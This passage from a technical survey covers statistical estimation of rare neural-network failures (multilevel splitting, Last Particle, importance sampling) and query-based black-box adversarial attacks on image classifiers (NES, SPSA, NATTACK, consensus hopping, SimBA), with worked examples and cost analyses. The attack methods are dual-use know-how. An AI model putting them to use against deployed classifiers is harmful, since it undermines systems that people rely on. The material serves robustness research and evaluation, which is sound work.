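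1. Draw N particles from the noise distribution and compute the margin of each.
2. Set the next level at the margin that the top tenth of the particles reach, or at zero if that margin is already positive.
3. Record the share of particles at or above the level. This is 0.1 in every round except possibly the last.
4. Discard the particles below the level and copy randomly chosen survivors until there are N particles again.
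5. Refresh each particle with a series of small random moves that keep it above the level.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

The particles that remain at the end are adversarial examples, and they approximate a random sample of the failures that the noise would cause.

The simulation takes two rounds on the two-pixel classifier from the first section, which fails on 5.8% of the allowed square. The first level is −0.027, because one tenth of the allowed changes give a margin at least that high. About 58% of the refreshed particles then have a positive margin, so the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.58, or 5.8%.

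Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ takes ten rounds. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the boundary is flat, the boundary is 6.36σ from the clean image. The first three levels are 1.28σ, 2.33σ and 3.09σ from the image, and the last step covers only 0.36σ.

### Metropolis-Hastings moves and the stopping threshold

Copying the survivors produces clumps of identical particles. The refresh step has to spread them out while preserving their distribution, which should be the original noise distribution restricted to inputs above the current level. Webb and colleagues do this with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC methods use a random walk whose positions follow a chosen distribution.

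From a particle at x, the algorithm proposes a nearby point x′ with probability density g(x′ | x). If the margin at x′ is below the level, it rejects the move. Otherwise it accepts with probability

A = min{1, q(x′) g(x | x′) / (q(x) g(x′ | x))}

where q is the density of the noise. After a rejection the particle stays where it is. The g terms correct for proposals that favour some directions, and they cancel if a step and its reverse are equally likely.

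With uniform noise and symmetric steps, the algorithm accepts every move that stays within the budget and above the level. With Gaussian noise, it also rejects some moves that lead away from the clean image. For example, if a move raises the squared length of the perturbation by 2σ², the algorithm accepts it with probability e⁻¹, or about 37%.

Suppose that a particle in the two-pixel example has changes of (0.09, 0.05) and a margin of 0.03, and that the level is −0.027. The algorithm accepts a move to (0.08, 0.02), which lowers the margin to 0.022 but keeps it above the level. It rejects a move to (0.06, 0.05), where the margin of −0.03 is below the level, and a move to (0.11, 0.05), which exceeds the budget. The particles get closer to failure only because the level rises, whereas PGD chooses each step to increase the margin. Choosing moves that way might find an error sooner, but the recorded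 shares would no longer estimate probabilities.

Some networks have no failures within the budget, so the levels would rise forever without reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore add a threshold, P_min, and the algorithm stops and returns zero once its running estimate falls below it. Each round multiplies the estimate by a number no greater than one, so the final estimate would also have been below P_min. In one experiment they set P_min to e⁻²⁵⁰, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

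### The cost of splitting

With 1,000 particles and 1,000 moves per particle in each round, ten rounds take about 10⁷ queries. Plain sampling takes 10¹², or 100,000 times as many, but its estimate is more accurate. Each recorded share in the particle simulation has a relative error of about 9.5%, and over ten rounds these errors combine to about 30%. Reducing the total error to 10% takes about 9,000 particles and 9 × 10⁷ queries, which is still 11,000 times fewer than plain sampling. These figures are a best case because they assume that the moves make the particles fully independent.

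With 1,000 moves per particle, particle simulation and plain sampling take about the same amount of computation when the probability of misclassification, p, is around 4 in a million. Plain sampling takes less when failures are more common than that.

Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, studied a version of the algorithm that can draw independent new particles above any level. They proved that its estimate is correct on average, and that the computation needed for a fixed relative error grows roughly as (log p)². If p falls from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻²⁰, splitting needs about four times as much computation, and plain sampling needs 10 billion times as much. They also found that when there are many particles, replacing only the worst one in each round gives the lowest variance and takes the least computation.

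### Last Particle

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) applied this one-at-a-time version, called Last Particle, to neural networks. In each iteration, the algorithm finds the particle with the lowest margin, makes that margin the new level, and replaces the particle with a refreshed copy of another particle. With N particles, each iteration multiplies the estimated probability by 1 − 1/N.

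The refresh step uses a proposal designed for Gaussian noise. If x is the current noise vector and z is a new draw from the same distribution, with mean zero, the proposed vector is

x′ = (x + sz) / √(1 + s²)

The division keeps the noise from growing, so x′ has the same distribution as x and the algorithm only has to check the margin. The number s sets the size of the move. For uniform noise, the algorithm moves Gaussian variables and converts them to uniform ones before querying the network.

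Tit and colleagues use the method as a hypothesis test. The user chooses a critical probability p_c and a significance level α. The algorithm runs for at most m iterations, and the network passes if the level is still below zero at the end. The number of iterations before the level exceeds zero follows a Poisson distribution with mean N log(1/p), so m can be chosen such that a network whose failure probability p is at least p_c passes with a probability of at most α.

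With two particles and p = 10⁻¹⁰, the simulation takes 46 iterations on average, and a limit of 69 gives a significance level of 0.001. Each iteration requires refresh moves, and Tit and colleagues typically use about 50. The table lists the maximum number of iterations at this significance level and the number of plain draws that would support the same conclusion if none caused an error.

| Critical probability | Particles | Maximum iterations | Queries at 50 moves each | Error-free plain draws |
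|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 | 69 | 3,450 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 20 | 529 | 26,450 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 2 | 177 | 8,850 | 7 × 10³⁰ |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 20 | 1,499 | 74,950 | 7 × 10³⁰ |

The cost of the test grows roughly as log(1/p_c), while the cost of plain sampling grows as 1/p_c.

Tit and colleagues say their method, Last Particle, needs four orders of magnitude fewer queries than that of Webb and colleagues. That is about right for a single iteration, but Last Particle needs more iterations. In the 10⁻¹⁰ example, it uses 3,450 queries, while Webb and colleagues' method uses 10⁷, about 2,900 times as many.

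Using two particles takes less computation but also provides less information. Each iteration halves the estimate, and the number of iterations typically varies by about seven, which changes the estimate by a factor of about 100. The test is also very conservative. With a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and two particles, a network passes half the time only if its true failure probability is about 10⁻¹⁵. With 20 particles, the true failure probability must be about 3 × 10⁻¹².

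The guarantee assumes that each refreshed particle is independent of the others. Tit and colleagues prove that the error from this assumption shrinks exponentially as the number of moves grows, if the proposals satisfy a technical condition. The proof does not establish that 50 moves are enough for a given network.

### Adding gradients

Random moves have trouble finding the few directions that raise the margin, especially in large images. With white-box access, the gradient can supply these directions. A strict cut-off at each level gets in the way, however, because it only separates allowed inputs from forbidden ones and has no useful slope. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, therefore replace the levels with smooth weights. They define

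V(x) = max(−M(x), 0)

which is the amount by which an input falls short of failing, and give each input a weight of e^(−βV(x)) relative to the noise distribution. At β = 0 the particles follow the original noise. As β grows, inputs far from failure lose weight, until only failures remain. The algorithm raises β in steps, and each step contributes one factor to the estimate:

average of e^(−(β′ − β)V(x)) over the particles at β

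After each increase it removes particles at random, most often those far from failure, and replaces them with copies of survivors. It then moves all the particles with Hamiltonian or Langevin moves, which are random but guided by a gradient. For an input that is still classified correctly, one part of the gradient raises the margin and another pulls the noise back towards its typical size. A Metropolis-Hastings check after each move keeps the distribution correct.

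Tit and colleagues compared this method with a version of their own algorithm that used random moves and with the splitting code of Webb and colleagues. They counted each gradient as two calls to the network. On a linear model with p = 10⁻⁶, the gradient methods were more accurate for a small number of calls, but this advantage disappeared as the number grew. At p = 10⁻¹², they remained clearly more accurate.

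One test used a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with uniform noise of up to 0.15 per pixel. Splitting needed at least 500 moves per particle in each round for its average estimate to match the reference probability. The Hamiltonian version needed ten, and its estimates varied much less. This 50-fold reduction in moves gives a smaller reduction in calls to the network, because one Hamiltonian move can require several gradients. Langevin moves, which use one gradient each, were slightly more efficient than Hamiltonian moves in the harder MNIST test.

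The gap was larger on ImageNet, where Tit and colleagues tested one image on each of two networks. For a ResNet-18 with noise of up to 0.01, splitting returned a failure probability of zero even with many particles and moves, while the gradient methods gave a positive estimate. For MobileNetV2 with noise of up to 0.13, both methods with random moves gave estimates that were too low. Two images are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that splitting can wrongly return zero on a large network.

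Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used splitting to estimate how often small language models rank a particular token first when this happens on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. Because text can't be changed in small continuous steps, they moved particles through the model's internal activations. Their gradient keeps the activations close to typical ones, and the rising levels push them towards the target token. The method had less bias than the strongest earlier one and was more accurate on models with one and four layers when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

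### Using a gradient attack to guide sampling

A gradient attack can also reduce the computation needed for the estimate by finding where to sample. In importance sampling, the tester draws noise from a different distribution that causes more failures, and weights each failure by how likely the original noise was to produce it. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) moves the centre of Gaussian noise to the most likely failure. When the noise is equally strong in every direction, this is the failure nearest the clean image.

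If the boundary is flat, the network misclassifies half of the draws from the moved distribution. For p = 10⁻¹⁰, estimating p to a relative error of 10% then takes about 730 draws, compared with 10¹² plain draws or tens of millions of queries for splitting. Almost all the difficulty is in finding the nearest failure, which is the problem gradient attacks address.

The estimate can be badly wrong if failures occur in two separate regions and the tester has found only one. Bai and colleagues explain that a draw may occasionally land in the other region and receive an enormous weight, which ruins the estimate. If no draw lands there, the estimate is too low. For networks and random forests with piecewise linear outputs, they therefore use exact optimisation to find every region that matters.

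In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) use adversarial attacks to find the failures instead. They report accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but acknowledge that the method depends on the attack succeeding and cannot handle images as large as those in ImageNet.

### Comparisons with formal verification

Researchers use formal verification to try to prove that a network has no failures in a region. On small networks, it can provide correct answers for checking particle methods.

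Webb and colleagues used a six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide, along with 500 properties, each stating that the network behaves correctly in a given region of inputs. Formal methods had shown that 172 of these properties had counterexamples and 328 did not. Splitting, with 10,000 particles and 1,000 moves per round, classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws per property missed the eight rarest violations. A run of splitting typically took 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

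Tit and colleagues tested Last Particle on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 networks advise an aircraft whether to turn and how sharply. They checked five properties of each network, for a total of 225 cases, using two particles, 40 moves per iteration and a critical probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. They compared the results with those of the ERAN toolkit's complete verifier, which can in principle settle every case.

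| Verifier's result | Passed Last Particle | Failed Last Particle |
|---|---|---|
| Property proved | 107 | 0 |
| Property not certified | 9 | 103 |
| No decision | 2 | 4 |

Last Particle was faster on four of the five properties and reached a decision in the six cases that the verifier left open. It also wrongly passed nine cases, and made the same decisions in all ten repeated runs. Tit and colleagues attribute these errors to a critical probability that was still too high. They may be right, but the failure regions would have to be extremely small. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and if these vary uniformly, a cube with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ has sides of only 10⁻¹⁰ of each input's range. It seems at least as likely that in some cases the particles gathered in the wrong part of the input space.

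On MNIST, Tit and colleagues used four networks and a faster, incomplete verifier, which can fail to prove a true property. Last Particle used a critical probability of 10⁻³⁵.

| L-infinity budget | Proved free of failures | Passed Last Particle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

The true share of images without adversarial examples should lie between the two columns. At a budget of 0.1 the columns differ by 63 percentage points, so for most images the two methods together don't determine whether an adversarial example exists. A successful gradient attack on any of these images would show that one does.

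Webb and colleagues made a similar comparison while training an MNIST network to resist perturbations of up to 0.1. On 50 test images, misclassifications under noise of up to 0.2 became rarer as training continued, but under noise of up to 0.3 they became more common after about 20 passes through the data. The verifier ran out of memory at both noise levels, so it could not have detected the change.

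Formal methods can also prove bounds on a failure probability, but their tests use much weaker thresholds. *BaB-prob* (2025) compared several of these methods at checking whether a network gives the desired answer on at least 95% of noisy inputs, with a limit of two minutes per case.

### Larger networks and gradient attacks

Webb and colleagues compared splitting with plain sampling on small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also tested a DenseNet with about 2 million parameters on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs in 100 classes. The two methods' estimates agreed closely wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure. For the DenseNet, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, while 5 million plain draws took about an hour. CIFAR-10 required more moves per particle than MNIST, whose images have about a quarter as many dimensions.

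Tit and colleagues tested Last Particle on 100 correctly classified ImageNet images per network, with a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵ and 20 moves per iteration.

| Network | L-infinity budget | Images that passed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.02 | 71% | 1,388 |
| MobileNet | 0.03 | 64% | 1,274 |
| MobileNet | 0.06 | 50% | 1,037 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.02 | 81% | 1,537 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 71% | 1,434 |
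| ResNet-50 | 0.06 | 59% | 1,160 |

None of these experiments included a gradient attack. Rossolini's results for a ResNet-50 allow a rough comparison, although he used different images. At a budget of 4/255, or about 0.016, PGD with 20 steps fooled his network on essentially every image using about 40 passes. Last Particle used almost 40 times as many queries at a slightly larger budget and still passed 81% of images. It is far worse than PGD at finding an adversarial example on an undefended network.

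The two results do not conflict, because a tiny failure probability is compatible with a nearby adversarial example. The half-space formula from the previous section shows how near. If the boundary is flat and the noise is Gaussian, a failure probability below a given threshold puts the boundary at least this far away:

| Failure probability below | Minimum distance | As a share of noise length, CIFAR-10 | As a share of noise length, ImageNet |
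|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.4σ | 11% | 1.6% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 7.9σ | 14% | 2.0% |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ | 14.9σ | 27% | 3.8% |
| e⁻²⁵⁰ | 22.2σ | 40% | 5.7% |

A network that passes at a probability threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ on an ImageNet image could thus have an adversarial perturbation one-fiftieth as long as the noise. If the boundary is not flat, the perturbation could be even shorter. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss counterexamples that an adversary could find, because these may lie in a region whose probability is below P_min or even zero. They recommend the method for errors that arise by chance.

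### How the particles can miss failures

A run that finds no failures is reliable, even for chance errors alone, only if the particles explored the whole region above each level. With too few moves, the copies stay close to the survivors they came from, so a large set of particles contains little more information than a few independent ones. In the MNIST experiments of Tit and colleagues, splitting with too few moves gave estimates far below the reference value. Webb and colleagues checked for this by increasing the number of moves until the estimate settled.

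More moves may not help if failures lie in separate regions. In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, Breitung (2017) constructed simple functions on which the early levels lead the particles away from the most likely failures. In *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) measured this effect on a function of this kind with two Gaussian inputs. The system fails if the first input exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. The first kind of failure is about 110 times as likely as the second, and the total failure probability is 3.19 × 10⁻⁵.

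Near the starting point, however, the score rises much faster as the second input grows. The early levels therefore keep the particles that move in this direction and discard those moving toward the more likely failures. By the time the score flattens, there are often no particles left moving toward those failures.

Kanjilal and Bect ran the standard method 10,000 times with 500 particles. Most runs gave estimates that were far too low, but a few very high ones raised the average to 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, which is almost exactly right. The typical error was a factor of about 78, and it was still about 5 with 4,000 particles.

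A classifier's margin can have the same shape, because it is the largest of several differences, one for each wrong class. One wrong class may at first gain quickly on the true class and then level off, while another gains slowly but overtakes the true class sooner. The early levels would then favour the first class even if most errors involve the second.

Repeated runs may not reveal the problem, since the particles can move to the same wrong region every time. On ACAS Xu, all ten runs made the same nine wrong decisions. Webb and colleagues report error bars too small to see, but their estimates' agreement with plain sampling and formal verification is better evidence, though plain sampling is practical only for fairly common failures and formal verification only for small networks.

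Kanjilal and Bect propose dividing the input space into sectors and setting separate levels in each, so that particles survive in every direction. Well-chosen sectors reduced the typical error with 500 particles from a factor of 78 to about 3, but sectors that grouped the main failure region with half of the smaller one barely changed it. Choosing sectors well requires some idea of where the failures are. The default is one sector for each combination of positive and negative inputs, which gives four sectors for two inputs but 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 image.

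## How noise samples can replace the gradient: algorithms and theory

Particle simulation estimates how rare failures are, but an attacker usually needs only one. An attacker who can see the model's scores can search for a failure much as in PGD, using the scores of noisy inputs to choose the direction of each step.

Let f be the quantity the attacker wants to maximise. In an untargeted attack this can be the margin, and in a targeted attack the log-probability of the chosen class. An input has d values, ξ is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, and Π is the same projection as in PGD. (Papers on consensus-based optimization usually minimise a loss, which only reverses the sign of f.)

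### Natural evolution strategies

NES replaces f with its average under Gaussian noise:

F(x) = E[f(x + σξ)]

The attacker can estimate the gradient of F without any derivative of f. Written as an integral over the noisy points z = x + σξ, the average is

F(x) = ∫ f(z) φ(z − x) dz

where φ is the density of the noise. Since x appears only in the density, differentiating with respect to x leaves f untouched. The density is proportional to exp(−‖z − x‖² / 2σ²), so its gradient is φ(z − x) · (z − x)/σ². Substituting z − x = σξ gives

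∇F(x) = E[f(x + σξ) ξ] / σ

The attacker can therefore draw noise vectors, weight each one by the score it produces, and average them.

In this raw form the estimate is very poor, because each term contains f(x)ξ/σ, which averages to zero but can be very large. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a margin of −5, the gradient has length 25, and σ = 0.001. With 50 draws, this term alone adds a random error about 1,600 times as long as the gradient.

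Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, avoid this with antithetic sampling, which pairs each noise vector with its opposite:

ĝ = (1/n) Σ [f(x + σξ_i) − f(x − σξ_i)] / (2σ) · ξ_i

The f(x) term and the second-order curvature term cancel. Each pair takes two queries and measures the slope of f along one random direction. The attack then runs PGD with added momentum, keeping the projection step and using ĝ in place of the true gradient.

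The two-pixel classifier from the first section shows why pairing matters. Its margin is −0.15 + 2u + v − 20v², where u and v are the changes to the two pixels, so the gradient at the clean image is (2, 1). Suppose σ = 0.05 and the random directions are (0.8, −0.5) and (−0.4, 1.3).

| Change (u, v) | Margin | Change with opposite sign | Margin | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.04, −0.025) | −0.1075 | (−0.04, 0.025) | −0.2175 | 1.1 |
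| (−0.02, 0.065) | −0.2095 | (0.02, −0.065) | −0.2595 | 0.5 |

Multiplying each direction by its slope and averaging gives ĝ = (0.34, 0.05). Both signs are correct, so a sign step of 0.08 moves the image to (0.58, 0.58), where the margin is −0.038. The first step of PGD reached the same point. Without the paired queries, the estimate from the left half of the table would be (−0.02, −2.19), and both signs would be wrong.

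An attacker can also divide ĝ by its Euclidean length instead of taking its sign. Roith and colleagues got better results this way, even under L-infinity budgets. In the example, a step of length 0.08 along ĝ gives a margin of +0.017, so the attack succeeds in one step.

### SPSA and NATTACK

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is almost the same algorithm as NES. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) uses it with directions v whose entries are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. SPSA divides the difference in scores by each entry of v, whereas NES multiplies by it, but the results are the same when the entries are ±1. The theory of SPSA rules out Gaussian directions because dividing by entries close to zero would give unbounded variance. Uesato and colleagues also tried NES and considered the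 choice between such methods relatively unimportant.

NATTACK, which Li, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced, searches for a distribution of adversarial inputs instead of a single one. It draws z from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, converts z to valid pixel values with

½(tanh(z) + 1)

and clips the result to the budget before querying the network. It then adjusts μ to raise the average score of these clipped samples. In each round it subtracts the mean from the scores and divides by their standard deviation, which removes the large constant term that pairing removes in NES. The update is otherwise the same weighted average of noise vectors. At the end, the attacker draws from the fitted distribution until a sample fools the network, and can keep drawing to obtain more adversarial examples. The method learns only the mean, and the attacker picks σ by trying several values.

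NES and NATTACK differ less in their reliance on smoothness than Li and colleagues suggest. They argue that NES, unlike NATTACK, depends on the gradient of f, which may be unreliable if the network is not smooth, but the identity behind NES also holds for functions without a gradient. The size of the noise may be a more important difference. NATTACK uses σ = 0.1 before the conversion to pixel values, which corresponds to up to 0.05 afterwards. This exceeds a common budget of 8/255, or 0.031, so many samples end up at the edge of the budget. Roith and colleagues run NES with σ = 0.001, so it measures little more than the local slope.

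Clipping samples only when querying the network can give different values of z the same clipped image and therefore the same score, which leaves flat regions with no direction to follow. Roith and colleagues found that this slightly hurt particle methods, and they project the particles instead. Li and colleagues, however, consider clipping before the query more stable than projecting after an uncertain gradient step.

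NATTACK's standard settings allow 600 rounds of 300 samples, or 180,000 queries per image. To shorten the search, Li and colleagues train a second network to predict a good starting value of μ from the clean image. Training it requires images on which the attack has already succeeded.

### Consensus-based optimization

CBO keeps a set of N particles spread over the budget. In each round it computes their consensus point, an average that favours particles with high scores:

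c = Σ w_i x_i / Σ w_i, with w_i = exp(α f(x_i))

If α = 0, this is the ordinary mean, and as α grows it approaches the best particle. Every particle then drifts towards c and receives random noise:

x_i ← Π(x_i − τλ(x_i − c) + √τ σ (x_i − c) ∘ ξ_i)

τ is the step size, λ is the strength of the drift, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The noise grows with a particle's distance from the consensus point, so distant particles explore widely and nearby ones make small adjustments. The noise fades as the particles gather.

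In the two-pixel example, take three particles and α = 20:

| Particle | Change (u, v) | Margin | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.06, −0.02) | −0.058 | 64% |
| B | (0.03, 0.05) | −0.090 | 34% |
| C | (−0.05, 0.03) | −0.238 | 2% |

The consensus point is (0.048, 0.005), where the margin is −0.050, better than at any of the three particles. With τ = 0.5 and λ = σ = 1, each particle moves halfway to this point before the noise is added. Particle C moves to (−0.001, 0.017). It started furthest from the consensus point in the first pixel, so it receives the most noise there. If its random numbers are −1.4 and 0.2, it lands at (0.096, 0.021), where the margin is +0.054 and the attack succeeds. If the first number were +1.4 instead, it would land at −0.098 in the first pixel, far from any error.

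The original CBO adds noise to every coordinate in proportion to the particle's full distance from c. In high dimensions this noise easily overwhelms the drift. In continuous time, the particles contract on average around a fixed consensus point only if 2λ > dσ². For a CIFAR-10 image with λ = 1, σ would have to be below about 0.026. If the noise in each coordinate depends only on the distance in that coordinate, the condition is 2λ > σ² in any dimension. Roith and colleagues use this coordinate-wise noise for their attacks. They use 50 particles and re-evaluate only ten in each round to save queries.

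### Consensus hopping

Riedl, Klock and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient is All You Need?*, derived a simpler method from CBO, called consensus hopping. If τλ = 1, the drift carries each particle all the way to the consensus point in one step. If the noise also has a fixed size σ instead of depending on distance, every new particle is simply c + σξ_i. The next consensus point is then

c′ = c + σ · Σ w_i ξ_i / Σ w_i, with w_i = exp(α f(c + σξ_i))

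Consensus hopping replaces the set of particles with a single moving point and samples fresh noise around it, as NES does. Both methods move the point by a weighted combination of the noise vectors. NES weights each vector by its score, while consensus hopping uses the exponential of the score and normalizes the weights to sum to one.

According to *From Consensus-Based Optimization to Evolution Strategies* (Fornasier, Huang and colleagues, 2026), roboticists have used the same scheme since 2017, calling it model predictive path integral control. It is also a basic evolution strategy, in which one parent produces N randomly altered offspring that together determine the next parent.

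### Gradient steps on a smoothed loss

Roith and colleagues worked out what NES and consensus hopping compute when the number of samples is infinite. NES follows the gradient of the average F. Consensus hopping follows the gradient of a different smoothed function:

F_α(x) = (1/α) log E[exp(α f(x + σξ))]

Differentiating it in the same way as F gives

∇F_α(x) = E[exp(α f(x + σξ)) ξ] / (ασ E[exp(α f(x + σξ))])

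so one hop is exactly a gradient step of size ασ²:

c′ = c + ασ² ∇F_α(c)

F weights all scores equally, while F_α favours the highest. Suppose 1% of the noisy inputs score one point higher than the rest. This raises F by 0.01, but at α = 10 it raises F_α by 0.54. Consensus hopping can therefore respond to a small promising region that has little effect on the NES average, but only if a sample lands there. With 50 independent samples, the chance that at least one does is only about 40%.

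When the noise is small, both methods also approximate a gradient step on f itself. For consensus hopping, the weight exp(α f(c + σξ)) is then close to

exp(α f(c)) · (1 + ασ ∇f(c)·ξ)

Multiplying by ξ and averaging gives ασ∇f(c) after the common factor exp(α f(c)) cancels. Roith and colleagues prove that if σ² shrinks in proportion to the step size τ, a step of either method equals τ∇f plus an error of order τ^{3/2}. With suitably decreasing step sizes, both methods come arbitrarily close to points where the gradient of f is zero.

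In their experiments the two methods performed almost identically, but the settings made this likely. They used the same code for both and changed only the gradient estimate, with α = 10 and σ = 0.001. If the gradient has length 25, the exponent αf varies by only about 0.25 between samples, and exponential weights are nearly linear over that range.

The convergence theorem also leaves out much of the attack problem. It requires the gradient of f to change gradually, but many networks have kinks, and the margin has one wherever the highest-scoring wrong class changes. The theorem assumes no projection step, so it does not cover a search confined to a budget. A point where the gradient is zero may be correctly classified, so reaching one does not guarantee a successful attack.

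The most serious limitation is the assumption of infinitely many samples. Roith and colleagues leave the finite case open, saying that extending their theorem to it would require good bounds on the variance of the estimates. Related results do cover finite numbers of particles. For example, Riedl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the consensus point of CBO follows gradient descent with an error that includes a term of order N^(−1/2). Another error term is of order τ, as large as the gradient step, so the theorem does not guarantee that each step improves the score.

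*Quantitative Mean-Field Limits for Recent Variants of Consensus-Based Optimization* (Haug, 2026) compares consensus hopping with N particles to the version with infinitely many. For a fixed number of steps, the average squared difference between corresponding particles shrinks as 1/N if the initial distribution has enough finite moments. Fornasier and colleagues combine this result with their own proof that the infinite version approaches the global optimum when α is large, which gives a guarantee for finitely many particles. However, the constant in this guarantee can grow exponentially with the number of steps and, on hard problems, is also worse in high dimension. The guarantee assumes that f has a single best point and falls off quadratically far away from it. Redefining f outside the budget can satisfy the second assumption, but a classifier may have many equally good adversarial examples,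 which would violate the first.

The theory also requires much larger values of α than those used in practice. The theorem of Riedl and colleagues requires α to be at least of order (d log d)/τ. For a CIFAR-10 image, d log d is about 25,000, while Roith and colleagues used α = 10 for consensus hopping. At α = 25,000, a particle whose margin is 0.001 higher than another's gets e²⁵ times the weight. With 50 particles, the consensus point would then almost always be the best particle, and the average would contain no information about the slope.

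### The price of dimension

The accuracy of a finite-sample estimate is easiest to calculate for paired NES on a linear function. Scale the true gradient g to length 1. The estimate is then the average of (g·ξ_i)ξ_i over n directions. Along g, each term contributes (g·ξ_i)², which averages to 1. In each of the d − 1 perpendicular directions, it contributes the product of two independent normal numbers, which averages to 0 but has a variance of 1. Averaging over n terms leaves a perpendicular error with a squared length of about d/n. The cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients is therefore about

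1 / √(1 + d/n) = √(n / (n + d))

SPSA gives practically the same result. The table assumes ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 150,528 values.

| Random directions | Queries with pairing | Cosine, CIFAR-10 | Cosine, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.13 | 0.018 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.058 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| 50,000 | 100,000 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

Backpropagation gives a cosine of 1 for one forward and one backward pass.

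Attacks that use only the model's predicted labels have a similar limitation. *QEBA* (2020) analyses one that estimates the gradient from B orthogonal directions, and finds that the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is c√(B/d), where c lies between 2/π and 1. For 100 directions on ImageNet, this is about 0.02.

An inaccurate gradient estimate can still be good enough for an attack. The NES estimate is a combination of the directions the attacker has tried, so the √(d/m) law of Fawzi and colleagues applies to it. If the perturbation budget is ten times the distance to a flat boundary, about 1,500 directions are enough on ImageNet. The attacker can also spread these directions over many steps. On a linear function, the estimates from separate steps add up, so only the total number of directions matters. On a curved function, smaller batches help because the attack can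 adjust as the gradient changes.

The loss of effect is similar for sign steps under an L-infinity budget. For a linear model whose weights all have the same magnitude, an estimate from 50 directions on CIFAR-10 has the correct sign for about 55% of the input values. The correct and incorrect changes partly cancel, so the step has about 10% of the effect of FGSM on CIFAR-10 and only 1.5% on ImageNet.

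### Coarse perturbations, frequencies and other priors

The attacker can reduce this price by searching in fewer dimensions. A common method is to choose a perturbation at low resolution and enlarge it to the size of the image. At 50 × 50 pixels with three colours, the search has 7,500 dimensions instead of 150,528. If the low-resolution perturbations can reproduce a component of the gradient whose length is a fraction ρ of the whole, the cosine becomes

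ρ · √(n / (n + 7,500))

With 50 directions, this is 0.081ρ, which is better than the original 0.018 if ρ is above about 0.22. A randomly chosen set of 7,500 dimensions would have a ρ of almost exactly 0.22, so it would bring no gain. Coarse perturbations help only because image classifiers respond more strongly to them than to random patterns. NATTACK uses the same method on ImageNet, drawing noise at 32 × 32 pixels.

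Another option is the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Roith and colleagues search over the lowest 28 frequencies in each direction, which leaves 2,352 dimensions. The transform preserves Euclidean length, so projecting onto an L2 budget works as before.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) supports the preference for low frequencies. It tested whether adding or subtracting a random direction lowered a ResNet-50's probability for an image's true class. At least one of the two did so for 98% of low-frequency DCT directions, but only 73% of single-pixel ones. Restricting the search to low frequencies can fail, however, because some images may have no low-frequency adversarial perturbation within the budget.

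*QEBA* also samples directions from a smaller space meant to contain more of the gradient, which raises the expected cosine between its estimate and the gradient on ImageNet from about 0.02 to 0.06. By the square-root law, reaching 0.06 with directions from the full space would take about nine times as many queries.

*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) gets more specific information from a substitute network by biasing the random directions towards that network's gradient. The attack estimates how well the substitute's gradient agrees with the target network's and sets the bias accordingly. On ImageNet, even a substitute gradient with a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to the target's is as accurate as an estimate from 1,520 random directions.

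*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) extends the idea to attackers who see only labels. Random directions all have about the same expected accuracy, so a crude estimate of each one's sign is enough. Gradients from different substitute models vary in quality, so the attack measures more precisely how much weight to give each one.

### Random search and particle swarms

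Random search, which keeps a change only if it improves the score, never estimates a gradient. SimBA, a version that Guo and colleagues introduced, chooses its changes from a set of perpendicular directions of length 1, such as single pixel values or DCT waves:

1. Pick a direction q that the attack has not yet used.
2. Add εq to the image and keep the change if the true-class probability falls.
3. Otherwise, subtract εq instead and keep that change if the probability falls.
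4. If neither change helps, discard q.
5. Repeat until the label changes.

Since the directions are perpendicular, the changes cannot cancel, and the L2 size of the perturbation after T updates is at most ε√T. For example, with ε = 0.2, 1,000 updates give a size of at most 6.3. Each update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

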